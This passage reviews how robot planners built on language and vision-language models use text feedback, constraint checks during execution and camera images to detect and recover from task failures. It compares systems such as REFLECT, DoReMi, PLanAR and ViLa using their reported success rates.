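A report of failure is enough for a retry but doesn't include the reason. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) used a language model to work out the reason from a written history of the run. The software took in colour and depth images, sound and the state of the gripper. It turned the images into a scene graph, a network in which the nodes are objects with their states and the links are relations such as "inside" or "on top of". Geometric rules determined the relations. For example, one object counted as inside another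 if more than half of its points lay within the other's outer shape. The software wrote the graph out as sentences whenever the graph changed, a sound started or stopped, or a step ended.

GPT-4 received a description of the scene at the end of each step and judged whether the step had achieved its subgoal. At the first failure, it also received the history up to that point. In one run, a robot that was supposed to put a pot of water on the stove arrived at 44 seconds with an empty gripper. The history included the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, so GPT-4 could explain that the pot had fallen on the way. If every step had worked but the task had still failed, GPT-4 compared the plan with the final scene. This revealed a plan that put the pot on one burner and turned on another.

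The researchers tested this on 100 failures they created in a simulator. The planner then wrote a new plan with or without the explanation.

| Cause of the failure | Corrected without an explanation | Corrected with one |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 42% | 79% |
| Planning | 56% | 81% |

In one case, a mug would not go into a coffee machine because a cup was already there. The planner moved the cup first when it was given this explanation, but repeated its original plan when it was not. The simulator supplied perfect object detection, and the software chose each object's state from a list written in advance. On 30 failures recorded with a real arm under a person's control, GPT-4 correctly explained 69% of the execution failures with sound and 50% without it. Liu and colleagues did not test corrected plans on the real arm.

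Sometimes an error message gives the reason for a failure. *Grounding LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback* (Bhat, Kaypak and colleagues, 2024) used messages from a simulator or a robot's controller, without any images. One language model wrote the plan, and a second turned each step into a command or skipped it if no command fitted. When a command failed, the first model received the error message, wrote an explanation and replanned from the failed step.

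On ten household tasks in VirtualHome, with five runs each, error messages raised the success rate from 38% to 54% with GPT-4, from 30% to 40% with PaLM 2 and from 26% to 36% with GPT-3.5. The gains levelled off after three rounds of feedback. With GPT-4, the average share of goal conditions met stayed at about 70%, so the messages probably helped most with tasks that were already nearly complete. The 29% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative, comparing the 54% with 42% for ProgPrompt, an earlier planner that writes code with built-in checks.

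They also ran seven block-arranging tasks with a simulated arm. In five of these, some objects or target positions were out of reach, and the planner could learn this only from the controller's error messages. GPT-4 completed all seven tasks. GPT-3.5 completed only the two in which everything was reachable, so it evidently could not use the messages. A controller could likewise report that the wide mug doesn't fit the gripper.

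Both tests gave the planner the objects' locations in advance. A simulator also has the exact state of every object, so it can report that the microwave is closed, whereas a controller in a real kitchen might report only that the arm met resistance. Bhat and colleagues found that the planner sometimes repeated a faulty step through several rounds, and they suggest adding a description of the scene to prevent this.

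### What a caption leaves out

The main objection to text feedback is that a description may omit the detail that decides the next step. Liu, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, argue that describing an image faithfully in words is difficult and that the planner loses information in the process. The ceiling on a planner without perception extends to this case. If $d$ is the description that the planner receives, then

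$$\Pr(\text{success}) \;\le\; \sum_{d} \max_{x} \sum_{s} P(s, d \mid I)\,\sigma(x, s)$$

The planner can use the best plan for each description, but it can't distinguish between scenes that have the same description. In the earlier example, the mug is on the counter in 50% of kitchens, on the table in 30% and in the dishwasher in 20%. Suppose the description is "a mug on a surface" for both the counter and the table. The best planner would then choose the counter when given that description and the dishwasher otherwise, and it would succeed in 70% of kitchens, compared with 50% without a description.

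Liu, Logeswaran and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-2, a small language model, trained on demonstrations in two household simulators. One version received no observations, one received captions from a separately trained model, and one received the images themselves in a form the language model could process. "Familiar" tasks resembled those in training.

| Input | VizALF, familiar | VizALF, unfamiliar | VirtualHome, familiar | VirtualHome, unfamiliar |
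|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observations | 35.4% | 22.4% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Captions | 53.2% | 20.3% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| Images | 55.3% | 27.8% | 20.6% | 7.5% |

Captions were nearly as good as images on familiar VizALF tasks but added almost nothing in VirtualHome. On unfamiliar VizALF tasks, the version with captions did slightly worse than the one with no observations. The captions may have been less accurate there, since the captioning model had also trained on the familiar tasks.

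Text feedback depends heavily on the quality of the description. A general captioning model led to a correct explanation for one of the 16 real execution failures in *REFLECT*, compared with 11 for purpose-built software. For one scene, the general model's caption was "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen", while the purpose-built software recorded that the fridge door was open and that an apple was in the white bowl.

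People can check text feedback, and any language model can use it. For *VIPER*, Aissi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) had a small VLM describe each image and trained a separate language model to choose actions from the descriptions. In one failed run, the robot took an apple instead of an egg. The description mentioned an apple but no egg, so the error came from the perception model, not the planner. When they trained a planner to use the image directly, its decisions were much harder to trace to anything in the picture.

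The descriptions did not noticeably hurt performance. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the text-based system did about as well as the best planner that took images, given the same training. Replacing the perception model with one about 36 times larger changed the text-based system's success rate by only two points, while replacing the language model with a smaller one lowered it from 72% to 57%. After more training, the full system reached 75%, compared with 91% for the best planner that received the simulator's own text. That text included objects that were not in the image, so the descriptions do not explain the whole gap.

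Text also helps some models use an image. *LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of repairing a plan after a failed step. The first column of results covers 524 tasks in VirtualHome, half of which had a container, such as a microwave or fridge, in an unexpected state. Each of the other columns covers 100 runs of table-top tasks in which the arm dropped blocks at random.

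| What the model received | Unexpected states, GPT-4o | Dropped blocks, GPT-4o | Dropped blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no replanning) | 50% | 19% | 19% |
| Text saying which step failed | 50% | 75% | 72% |
| An image, then a new plan at once | 52% | 67% | 82% |
| An image, then a description and an explanation before the new plan | 94% | 67% | 86% |

For dropped blocks, telling the planner that the step had failed was usually enough, because the right response is to pick up the block again. That message was useless for the containers, where the planner needed to know the cause. Supplying an image barely helped with the containers unless the model wrote a description first. In the most successful version, the model used the image only to write the description, then wrote the new plan from text alone. The description worked because the model had been asked about a particular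 failed step, whereas a general caption doesn't answer a specific question.

These were 2024 models, and newer ones may need the intermediate text less. But in 2025 Wang and colleagues still supplied object positions as text, because the VLMs in their tests could not estimate them reliably from images. Models also differ in how well they use text. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes a navigation experiment in which an agent received only the distance and direction of its goal. The agent succeeded in 46% of familiar episodes with a 27-billion-parameter model and 7% with a 9-billion-parameter one.

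*UniPlan* (2026) shows that the information loss is still measurable. Its planner keeps images of each place it might visit. When the researchers replaced the images with a scene graph that a VLM had written in advance, average success fell from 83.75% to 72.5%. The graph left out details, such as whether a container was empty, that the planner could look up in the images when it needed them.

### Text alongside images

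Recent systems mostly combine text feedback with images. In *FRAMES* (2026), the planner for a humanoid robot receives the current image, the result of each earlier skill, and a separate monitoring model's verdict and explanation. The text describes past events that the current image may not show. *MessyMem* (2026) keeps a scene graph in text, links its entries to selected camera frames, and adds what the robot discovers by acting, such as the contents of a container. The planner can consult those frames when the text is not enough.

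A stored description goes out of date unless it is updated. *ADM-Planner* (2026) repeats, on a larger scale, Inner Monologue's comparison between a single object list and repeated ones. In the hardest scenario of a simple grid simulator, the robot succeeded in 62% of runs with a record of the initial scene and 97% when it kept updating the record. Also filtering the record for relevance raised success to 100% and cut the amount of text by about 96%. A fixed rule chose the actions in this test, so the result shows the value of current information, not a language model's ability to use it.

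The wording of the action history also matters. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) instructs its planner to treat the history as "attempted commands, not guaranteed state changes". After each action, the planner receives a written comparison of images taken before, during and after it. If a mug is still visible on the counter after a pick-up command, the planner should rely on the image rather than the command.

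Planners can now consult a person through an ordinary tool call. The planner in *FEIJOA* (2026), which uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, can ask the operator a question and receive the answer in the same form as any other feedback. It can also declare that the task has failed, which is the right response to the wide mug if nobody offers another mug.

If reports arrive only at the end of a skill, the planner still can't respond to a failure while the skill is running. In the transcript above, the robot carries on to the cupboard after the mug has fallen. DoReMi, a later system, tried to reduce this delay by checking for problems during the skill.

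## Constraint checks: comparing the scene with the plan during execution

If a robot drops a mug halfway to the cupboard, finishing the trip is pointless. To stop the robot early, the software needs a condition that should hold throughout the trip, such as "the robot is holding the mug", and a way to check it against the camera images.

### Conditions before, during and after a step

A precondition must be true before a step can start, an effect is something the step should make true, and a constraint must stay true while the step runs. A success detector checks once, after the step ends, whether it succeeded. A precondition check runs before the step, so it can also detect changes the robot did not cause, such as a person closing the cupboard. A constraint check runs repeatedly while the robot moves.

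The table applies these terms to the obvious plan for the mug.

| Step | Preconditions | Effects | Must stay true for later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the counter | None | Robot at the counter | Hand empty, mug on the counter, cupboard open |
| Pick up the mug | Robot at the counter, hand empty, mug on the counter | Robot holding the mug | Cupboard open |
| Go to the cupboard | None | Robot at the cupboard | Robot holding the mug, cupboard open |
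| Put the mug in the cupboard | Robot at the cupboard, holding the mug, cupboard open | Mug in the cupboard | None |

The last column follows from the other two. Write $\text{Pre}(l_i)$ for the preconditions of step $l_i$, $\text{Eff}(l_i)$ for what the step makes true, and $R_i$ for everything that must be true before step $i$ if the rest of the plan is to work. For a plan of $n$ steps, $R_{n+1}$ is the goal. Working backwards from there,

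$$R_i = \big(R_{i+1} \setminus \text{Eff}(l_i)\big) \cup \text{Pre}(l_i)$$

Anything in $R_{i+1}$ that step $i$ does not bring about must stay true throughout step $i$. For the mug, $R_1$ includes "the cupboard is open", because the last step needs an open door and no step opens it. Checking $R_1$ against a photograph before the robot moves would therefore reject the obvious plan in the scene with the shut cupboard. It would also reject the plan for the wide mug, if someone had listed "the mug fits the gripper" as a precondition of picking it up and the software could measure the mug.

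Other constraints are unrelated to later steps. For example, a robot carrying a full cup has to keep it level, and a walking robot has to avoid obstacles.

Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, measured how much it helps to check preconditions before a step and effects after it. They tested a robot on five simulated household tasks and made half of all grasps and cuts fail. The robot completed 66.5% of the tasks with both kinds of check, 53.0% when it checked only effects and 41.5% when it checked only preconditions. Checking effects probably helped more because the most common failures happened during a step. Asking a VLM about a visible fact, such as whether the robot was holding the cup, worked better than asking whether the robot had successfully picked it up.

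### DoReMi: a question every 0.2 seconds

*DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has the language model write the constraints. The model picks the most probable next skill, then writes its constraints by continuing the text after the word "Constraint:". If the robot has just picked up a box and the next skill is to walk somewhere, the constraint is that the robot holds the box. A small VLM, BLIP-2, receives the current image with a question about each constraint and answers yes or no. An answer takes less than 0.1 seconds, and the software repeats the check every 0.2 seconds. If any answer is "no", the robot abandons the skill, the software adds the violated constraint to the prompt, and the language model plans again.

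A constraint can also check that the result of an earlier step still holds. In one example, the robot stacks a red block on a brown one and then a green block on the red one. While it handles the green block, the list of constraints still includes "the red block is on the brown block", so the planner detects if the red block falls off.

The researchers tested block stacking in a simulator with a 20-second limit. They added an error of up to 3 cm to each placement, and in a harder version the arm also had a 10% chance per second of dropping the block it was holding. Each result is an average over 48 attempts.

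| Method | Placement errors | Placement errors and drops |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, running each step once | 31% | 21% |
| CLIPort, repeating a step until it works | 74% | 33% |
| Inner Monologue | 75% | 34% |
| DoReMi | 86% | 55% |
| Inner Monologue with perfect feedback | 91% | 64% |

Inner Monologue replans from text reports at the end of each step. It used the same VLM as DoReMi, except in the last row, where it received perfect reports. With those, it did better than DoReMi did with imperfect reports every 0.2 seconds, so accuracy seems to have mattered more than speed in this task. Each stacking step lasts only a second or two, so catching an error before the step ends saves little time.

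Detecting problems quickly mattered more for a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk. When the robot carried a box that it had a 4% chance per second of dropping, Inner Monologue with perfect feedback and DoReMi with a further-trained VLM both succeeded in 96% of attempts, but DoReMi took 37 seconds on average and Inner Monologue took 61. When the robot walked past unexpected obstacles, DoReMi succeeded in 90% of attempts. Inner Monologue succeeded in 40% even with perfect feedback, because the feedback came after the collision.

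The VLM was the weak point in cluttered scenes. In the hardest version of a task to collect several foods, DoReMi succeeded in 37% of simulated attempts. Further training the VLM on only 128 labelled images raised this to 91%. On a real humanoid, the same training raised success from 20% to 90% for collecting food and from 20% to 80% for stacking blocks.

A later comparison was less favourable to DoReMi. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) reran it on a similar stacking task, with 60 attempts per setting. With placement errors of up to 3 cm, DoReMi and Inner Monologue both succeeded 40% of the time. With a 30% chance of a drop each second, DoReMi succeeded 77% of the time and Inner Monologue 75%, though DoReMi was faster, taking 34 seconds against 43. The time limit was 70 seconds instead of 20, so a slow recovery was less likely to count as a failure. This may explain part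 of the difference from the original results. Zhou and colleagues were also testing a rival system of their own.

### Constraints written as code

Another method replaces repeated questions to a vision-language model with a short program. For each subgoal, GPT-4o lists the constraints that must hold during the step and those that must hold when it ends. A segmentation model finds the relevant parts of the objects and reduces them to a few points in three dimensions. GPT-4o then writes code that calculates distances and angles between these points, and a tracker updates their positions as the robot moves. For example, a pan might count as level while it tilts by less than 15 degrees. GPT-4o writes the code once per subgoal, so it doesn't have to answer more questions while the robot moves.

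In the stacking test, this system succeeded in 63% of attempts with placement errors and 88% with drops. It also had a clear advantage in pouring tea, where the researchers tilted the pot during the task. The angle of a teapot is hard for a VLM to judge from one image, and DoReMi's false verdicts reduced the underlying controller's success rate from 10–20% to zero. With the code checks, the robot succeeded in 30% to 50% of attempts, depending on the disturbance. Each setting had only ten attempts, but the result makes sense for constraints that depend on measurement. The wide mug is another case where a measured distance is more useful than a "yes" or "no".

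### PLanAR: checking the effects of a formal plan

To use the formula for $R_i$, someone must write down each skill's preconditions and effects, and the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard way to do this. A domain file defines the possible facts, such as "holding" or "on top of", and gives each action's preconditions and effects. A problem file lists the objects in one scene, the initial facts and the goal. A search program then finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and satisfies every precondition. If the problem file includes the fact that the cupboard is shut, the shortest plan is to open it before fetching the mug.

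*PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) combined this method with camera checks on real robot arms. A VLM turns the instruction and an image into a problem file, and a search program called Fast Downward finds the plan. The VLM checks each action's preconditions against a new image before the action, and its effects afterward. If the effects are missing, the robot tries the action again, and if a precondition is false, the VLM writes a new problem file. A final check tests whether the goal has been met.

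To separate the effects of the formal plan and the checks, the researchers had a robot put three fruits in a bowl. After the second grasp, a person took the fruit out of the gripper and put it back on the table. Two versions, one in which the VLM wrote the steps directly and one that used the formal plan without checks, performed about equally well. Both continued as if the gripper still held the fruit. The full system detected that the grasp had failed and replanned. In one run its next grasp also missed, but it detected that failure too and eventually put all three fruits in the bowl.

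The formal plan therefore added little without the checks. This was partly because the order of the fruits does not matter, so a formal planner has few dependencies to work out. The disturbance was also the kind of failure that an effect check should catch.

PLanAR does not check anything while an action is running. In the slipping-mug scene, the effect check after "pick up the mug" would pass, and the robot would walk to the cupboard without the mug. The precondition check for the next step would then fail, because the robot would no longer be holding the mug. The robot would not reach into the cupboard with an empty gripper, but it would still waste the trip.

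The value of step-by-step checks also depends on the task. When the researchers disturbed the first grasp in a stacking task, the robot never succeeded without checks, because the error left the stack in the wrong order. A single check at the end caught the mistake only after the robot had built on top of it, so correcting it took more actions. In sorting, one mistake does not affect the other objects, so occasional checks were more efficient.

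### How well VLMs write formal descriptions

A search program can guarantee that its plan satisfies the problem file, but the file may not match the room. He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, tested how well two VLMs, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B, could write these files. They used three test sets. The first had 102 arrangements of real blocks, each photographed from four angles, with plans that averaged 12 steps. The second had 150 simulated household tasks, with several partial views of each home. The third was an existing set of ten simulated block problems.

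The VLMs received a correct domain file and wrote the problem file, which a search program then used to find a plan. This worked much better on all three sets than a baseline in which the VLMs wrote the whole plan themselves. Every problem file had valid syntax, so the remaining errors were in the content.

The models left out true facts more often than they added false ones. For example, a block that stands on the table with nothing on top needs two facts, "on the table" and "clear", and the model often wrote only one. PDDL treats any missing fact as false, so the search may find no way to pick up the block and return no plan. An omission can also be harmless, as when the file leaves out "the cupboard is open" and the search adds an unnecessary step to open it.

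Having the VLM describe the scene in words before writing the file helped Qwen3-VL but not GPT-5.2. Qwen3-VL, the weaker model, mainly had trouble identifying the relations between objects in the images. GPT-5.2 described the starting scene about as accurately as the goal, but still had trouble with scenes it had to piece together from several views.

The title's claim, "cannot plan", is stronger than the evidence. The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which leaves a model little room to reason through a 12-step plan, and they suggest that a lack of reasoning may explain the poor results. The experiment also covered only the starting scene, with no robot to carry out the plan or change the room.

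*ViPlan* (2025) compared two ways of planning. In one, a VLM chose the steps. In the other, a formal planner chose them and a VLM checked the planner's conditions against images. The second method did better on block problems, solving 46% of them, but the first did better on household tasks. In those tasks, errors in the checks compounded, and general knowledge of homes helped the VLMs that chose their own steps. A formal planner can use that knowledge only if someone has put it in the domain file.

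### ProAct-VLM: replanning before a failure is complete

A constraint check detects a dropped mug only after the failure, but some failures can be seen before they happen. If someone puts a box in front of the object the robot is about to grasp, for example, the robot still has time to move the box first. *ProAct-VLM* (Ahmed, Moured and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner designed for such cases.

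Its monitor uses vision software to detect objects and track their positions and orientations more than 20 times a second, instead of asking a VLM about constraints. It compares the current scene with a slightly earlier one and looks for a new object, a missing object or a new instruction from the user. If any of these occurs, the robot stops and the VLM receives a new image, with each object numbered, and writes a new plan.

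The researchers tested the plans on a sorting task with seven scenarios, such as an object landing in the wrong basket or an extra cube appearing, and ran ten trials per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans were correct every time. The average plan success rate was 89% for GPT-4o, 70% for Llama 4 Maverick, 40% for Qwen 2.5-VL and 21% for Claude Opus 4. All five models are now old. In a demonstration of the full cycle on a real arm, a new object appeared during the task and the robot finished with a revised plan.

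Ahmed and colleagues argue that planners that react only after a failure would collide with a newly placed obstacle or reach for an object that someone has removed. This is plausible, but they describe such cases without measuring how often each approach succeeds.

The monitor's list of checks is fixed, so a constraint omitted by the planner can't cause it to miss a change. But the list is short. Closing a cupboard door neither adds nor removes an object, so it would not trigger replanning, and a mug that falls out of the gripper but stays in view might not either. The system also needs a three-dimensional model of every object and a camera view of the whole workspace, so it suits a factory better than a kitchen.

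### Forgotten constraints and false alarms

In DoReMi, the language model writes the constraints that the VLM checks. If it writes "no obstacle in front of the robot" for the walk to the cupboard but omits "the robot is holding the mug", the VLM can answer every question correctly and still miss a dropped mug. Calculating constraints from the preconditions and effects in a domain file avoids this omission, but the file can have gaps too. Guo, Mai and colleagues found that producing a reliable domain file takes repeated revision by hand. *FRAMES* asks its planner to write preconditions, success conditions and failure conditions for every skill, which gives the model more chances to include the important condition.

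A list of conditions can also be too strict. *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (2026) uses a VLM to recognise the state of a skill and compares each change with a graph of permitted changes. When a normal change is missing from the graph, the monitor raises false alarms until a person adds it.

Checking constraints more often makes a false alarm more likely. In the food-collecting task, DoReMi's VLM wrongly rejected 27 of 105 satisfied constraints before further training and 6 of 105 afterwards. These figures assume that a "positive" in the paper's counts means a satisfied constraint. A five-second skill involves 25 checks, so at the lower error rate only about 23% of such skills would finish without a false alarm if errors were independent. The robot's 91% success rate suggests that many errors occurred together in similar images or that the planner chose the same step again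 after a false alarm. False alarms do more harm when the planner changes the plan in response. In Zhou and colleagues' test, DoReMi sometimes misjudged a correctly placed block as fallen and repeated the previous step.

PLanAR checks less often but has a similar problem. The paper tested VLMs on 61 checks from real runs. Sorting three objects takes six checks, so the last column shows the chance that all six are right if errors are independent.

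| Model | Correct checks | Seconds per check | Six correct in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 5.3 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.4% | 13.3 | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.6% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 64.8% | 7.1 | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.2% | 8.6 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 sometimes classified the gripper as empty after a successful grasp, and a robot that used it for planning and checking completed none of its sorting trials. With Gemini 3 Flash, the robot completed 80% of its trials. Both models now have successors, and a single wrong check may only lead to a retry.

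Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if its only response is to stop and start the task again. If $\phi$ is the share of attempts that would fail, the highest acceptable rate of false alarms is

$$f^* = \frac{\phi}{1-\phi} \times \frac{\text{average cost saved per failure by stopping early}}{\text{average extra cost of a false alarm}}$$

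In their simulated tasks, even a detector that caught every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts before it did more harm than good. The controllers rarely failed, and a needless restart was much worse than letting a failed attempt run out of time. In *FRAMES*, a VLM checked a simulated humanoid about once a second and caught 48 of 50 failures, but it also rejected 4 of 50 successful runs, or 8%. In three of those four, the robot's hands looked as if they were touching a box but were not. As with retries, a false alarm does less harm if the robot can resume the step.

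### Hidden objects and late answers

The robot often blocks its own view. In the test of monitoring graphs, the VLM was unsure of the state for most of the time the robot held a cup, because the robot partly hid the cup. When the cup fell, the VLM recognised this after a slight delay. In another run, it classified the cup as placed because a different cup was already on the counter.

Additional camera views help. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks, reducing the system to a single camera lowered the success rate from 65% to 40%. Oloo and colleagues instead let the robot move to get a better view. Their software asks the VLM the same question in five different wordings. If the answers disagree, or the VLM rates the view as inadequate, it suggests a direction to move in and the robot looks again. In 100 trials on a real robot, 72 of which included an unexpected problem, this system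 succeeded in 88%, compared with 76% for a similar system that did not choose its own views. Looking again takes time, though, and moving doesn't always give the robot a new view of an object it is holding.

Averaging over several images makes a check's result more stable but delays it. *Robo-MLT* (2026), a system for medical laboratory work, identifies the current stage of a procedure from its most recent images. It recognised nearly all stage changes correctly with six images, but with eight it was late 26 times, because most of the images still showed the previous movement.

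The planner then needs time to respond. In *Robo-MLT*, the controller keeps following the old instruction while it waits for the new plan, even if the object it was reaching for has gone. It may leave the workspace in a state that the new plan can't handle. DoReMi avoids this by stopping the skill first. But stopping early does not guarantee recovery. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 66 failed attempts from saved moments and tried either continuing or backing the arm away with a fixed manoeuvre. In 32 of them, neither response reached an estimated 50% chance of success from any saved moment, including the earliest.

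## Planners that take the camera image as input

A VLM can also write the plan, whereas in DoReMi it only checks the scene. Hu, Lin and colleagues built such a planner, ViLa, in November 2023, using GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

### One image, one plan, one step

ViLa sends GPT-4V the current camera image, the instruction and a list of the steps the robot has already run. GPT-4V writes a complete plan, but the robot runs only the first step. The camera then takes a new image, the software adds the step to the list, and GPT-4V writes another complete plan. With $x_t$ for the plan at step $t$ and the other symbols as before,

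$$x_t = \text{VLM}(o_t,\, I,\, l_1, \ldots, l_{t-1}), \qquad l_t = \text{the first step of } x_t$$

The loop ends when the first step in the plan is "done". As in SayCan, the robot carries out one step before the planner runs again, but this planner has the image and must write out the rest of the task before the robot moves. In the shut-cupboard scene, it can therefore take the door into account before the robot picks up the mug, provided the cupboard is in the picture.

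In the slipping-mug scene, the next image would show an empty gripper, but the list of completed steps would still include "pick up the mug". To recover, the model must give the image more weight than the list. The wide mug is a harder case because a photograph has no scale and ViLa's prompt does not include how far the gripper opens.

The prompt lists five kinds of skill: picking up, placing, pouring, opening and closing. It has no worked examples but includes some general rules. If the target is out of sight, the robot has to look for it, and if other objects block it, the robot has to move them first.

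### The argument against separate detectors

Hu, Lin and colleagues object that a separate vision module passes on the same kinds of facts whatever the task needs. A detector, for example, gives scissors the same label in every room. In one of their tests, the robot has to clear a table of things that are unsuitable for a children's art class. It should remove the screwdriver and the fruit knife but leave the scissors, because paper cuttings on the table show that the class needs them.

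Hidden objects cause a different problem. If a can is inside a closed fridge, a detector won't find it, and the affordance score for picking it up is close to zero. That score is accurate, but it doesn't lead the planner to open the fridge. A VLM can combine the image of the closed fridge with the general knowledge that people keep drinks in fridges.

The ceiling on success makes part of this argument precise. Suppose software produces the description $d$ from the image $o$. Then

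$$\sum_{d} \max_{x} \sum_{s} P(s, d \mid I)\,\sigma(x, s) \;\le\; \sum_{o} \max_{x} \sum_{s} P(s, o \mid I)\,\sigma(x, s)$$

A planner with the image could always reproduce the description and follow the same plan, so its best possible success rate is at least as high as that of a planner given only the description. When the description was "a mug on a surface", the best planner succeeded in 70% of kitchens. With a picture that shows whether the surface is the counter or the table, it could succeed in all of them. A real VLM may do worse than the best possible planner because it may miss a detail that a good detector would have reported.

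### ViLa's results in 2023

The first experiment had eight tasks on a real tabletop, with ten variations of each. The baselines were SayCan and Grounded Decoding. The scores measure plan success.

| Task | SayCan | Grounded Decoding | ViLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour chips, sometimes from a closed cabinet | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Bring a can, sometimes from a closed fridge | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Bring a plate that has fruit on it | 0% | 0% | 100% |
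| Take out a toy from behind other objects | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Choose the heroes from three toy figures | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| Pick out the fresh fruit | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Stack containers by size | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Clear the table for an art class | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| All tasks | 13% | 20% | 80% |

In the plate task, SayCan's detector found the apple, the banana and the plate, but its output did not show that the fruit was on the plate. SayCan therefore went straight for the plate, while ViLa moved the fruit first.

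A VLM can also accept a picture as part of the instruction. ViLa arranged sushi to match a photograph in eight of ten attempts. In another task, it put vegetables on the plate that a finger was pointing at in a picture, and it succeeded in all ten attempts.

Four more tasks tested whether new images help during execution. The comparison was a version of ViLa that planned once from the first image.

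| Task | One plan from the first image | New image and plan after every step |
|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks, with some placements failing | 20% | 90% |
| Pack bags of chips while a person takes one out | 0% | 100% |
| Find a stapler in one of three closed places | 30% | 90% |
| Hand a can to a person | 20% | 80% |

The low scores in the middle column follow almost directly from the setup. The researchers made a placement fail in eight of the ten stacking runs, and the open-loop version succeeded in the other two. In the packing task, a person always took a bag back out, so the open-loop version never finished. In the handover, the person's hand was in view from the start in two runs of ten. The stapler was in the top drawer three times, the bottom drawer four times and the cabinet three times, so no single guess could find it in more than 40% of runs. The right-hand column is more informative,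 because it shows that GPT-4V responded correctly to the new images in 36 of 40 runs.

Hu, Lin and colleagues also ran 16 simulated tasks, 20 times each. Six of these were "familiar" tasks, which they used for worked examples or for training the baselines.

| Simulated tasks | GPT-4 without images | Grounded Decoding | ViLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and bowls, familiar | 0% | 18.3% | 78.3% |
| Letters, familiar | 25.0% | 51.7% | 88.3% |
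| Blocks and bowls, unfamiliar | 22.0% | 23.0% | 81.0% |
| Letters, unfamiliar | 15.0% | 42.0% | 82.0% |

Grounded Decoding did better than ViLa on only two of the 16 tasks, spelling a word (80% against 75%) and picking out symmetrical letters (55% against 40%). ViLa needed three worked examples in its prompt for the block tasks, because GPT-4V could not recognise the simulated blocks and bowls without them.

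### How fair the comparison was

The gap between 20% and 80% in the real tests is too large to be due to chance, but the image may not account for all of it, because ViLa also had a stronger language model than the baselines. SayCan and Grounded Decoding need the probability of each word, which OpenAI's interface did not provide at the time, so they ran on Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

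Hu, Lin and colleagues respond that the choice of language model mattered little, because GPT-4 without images did no better than Llama 2 in the simulation. This is weak support because neither model received any information about the blocks on the table, and a planner that doesn't know which blocks exist will usually fail, however well it reasons. A better test would have given GPT-4 a good written description of the scene, but the study did not include one. The experiments therefore show that a VLM with an image beats a weaker language model with a detector, but not that an image beats an accurate description.

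The baselines were also weaker than the originals in some ways. SayCan's robot had learned from many attempts which objects it could pick up, whereas this version relied on the OWL-ViT detector. Grounded Decoding succeeded in 50% of unfamiliar block tasks in its own paper and 23% here. Hu, Lin and colleagues had changed the language model and replaced the learned controller with scripted skills that used the simulator's true object positions. They replaced the controller because it often handled the right object even when the planner had named the wrong one, which would have hidden planning errors.

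The paper describes the real robot's skills as scripts, but according to its appendix, a person steered the arm with a hand-held device for simple skills and guided it by hand for harder ones, such as opening a drawer. The 80% therefore measures planning alone.

The choice of tasks favored ViLa too. Four of the eight depended on spatial layout and four on object properties, the two kinds of information that the paper argues detectors fail to pass on. ViLa's prompt also contained the rule about moving blocking objects, which is most of the solution to the plate and toy tasks.

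### Planners above learned controllers

ViLa assumed that every skill would work. Since 2025, robot companies and laboratories have used a VLM to plan and a VLA to carry out the plan, and the VLA sometimes fails.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, takes this approach with two copies of the same small VLM, one trained to choose commands and the other, π0, to move the arms. The planner runs again every second, or immediately when a person speaks. In the slipping-mug scene, the planner could send the robot back before it reached the cupboard, whereas ViLa would wait for the step to end.

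Hi Robot trained its planner on demonstrations cut into segments of one to three seconds, each labeled with a command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". Given the images and the command, a larger vision-language model generated requests that could have led to it, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The planner learned to predict the command from the request and the images. As a result, it could respond to remarks that make sense only with an image, such as "that's not trash".

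The tests were clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials of each per method. An evaluator who did not know which system was running judged what share of the planner's commands fitted both the request and the scene. On average, this share was over 40% higher for Hi Robot than for GPT-4o, a much larger model that planned for the same controller. GPT-4o also received the images and a list of common commands, but it named objects wrongly, once asked for a "bermuda triangle", and told the robot to pick things up while its gripper was full. In early 2025, a general VLM could therefore still plan poorly even with images. When a person typed the commands instead, the controller carried them out almost perfectly, which suggests that most of the failures came from planning.

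Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) measured this more directly by comparing a planner called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 with a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same controller for both. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 divides the task into steps, decides when each one is finished and can search the web, for example to check the weather forecast before the robot packs a suitcase. The table shows why subtasks failed.

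| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or command | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Controller failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| All failures | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans. The controller, which was the same model, also failed less often, perhaps because the better planner's commands were easier to follow.

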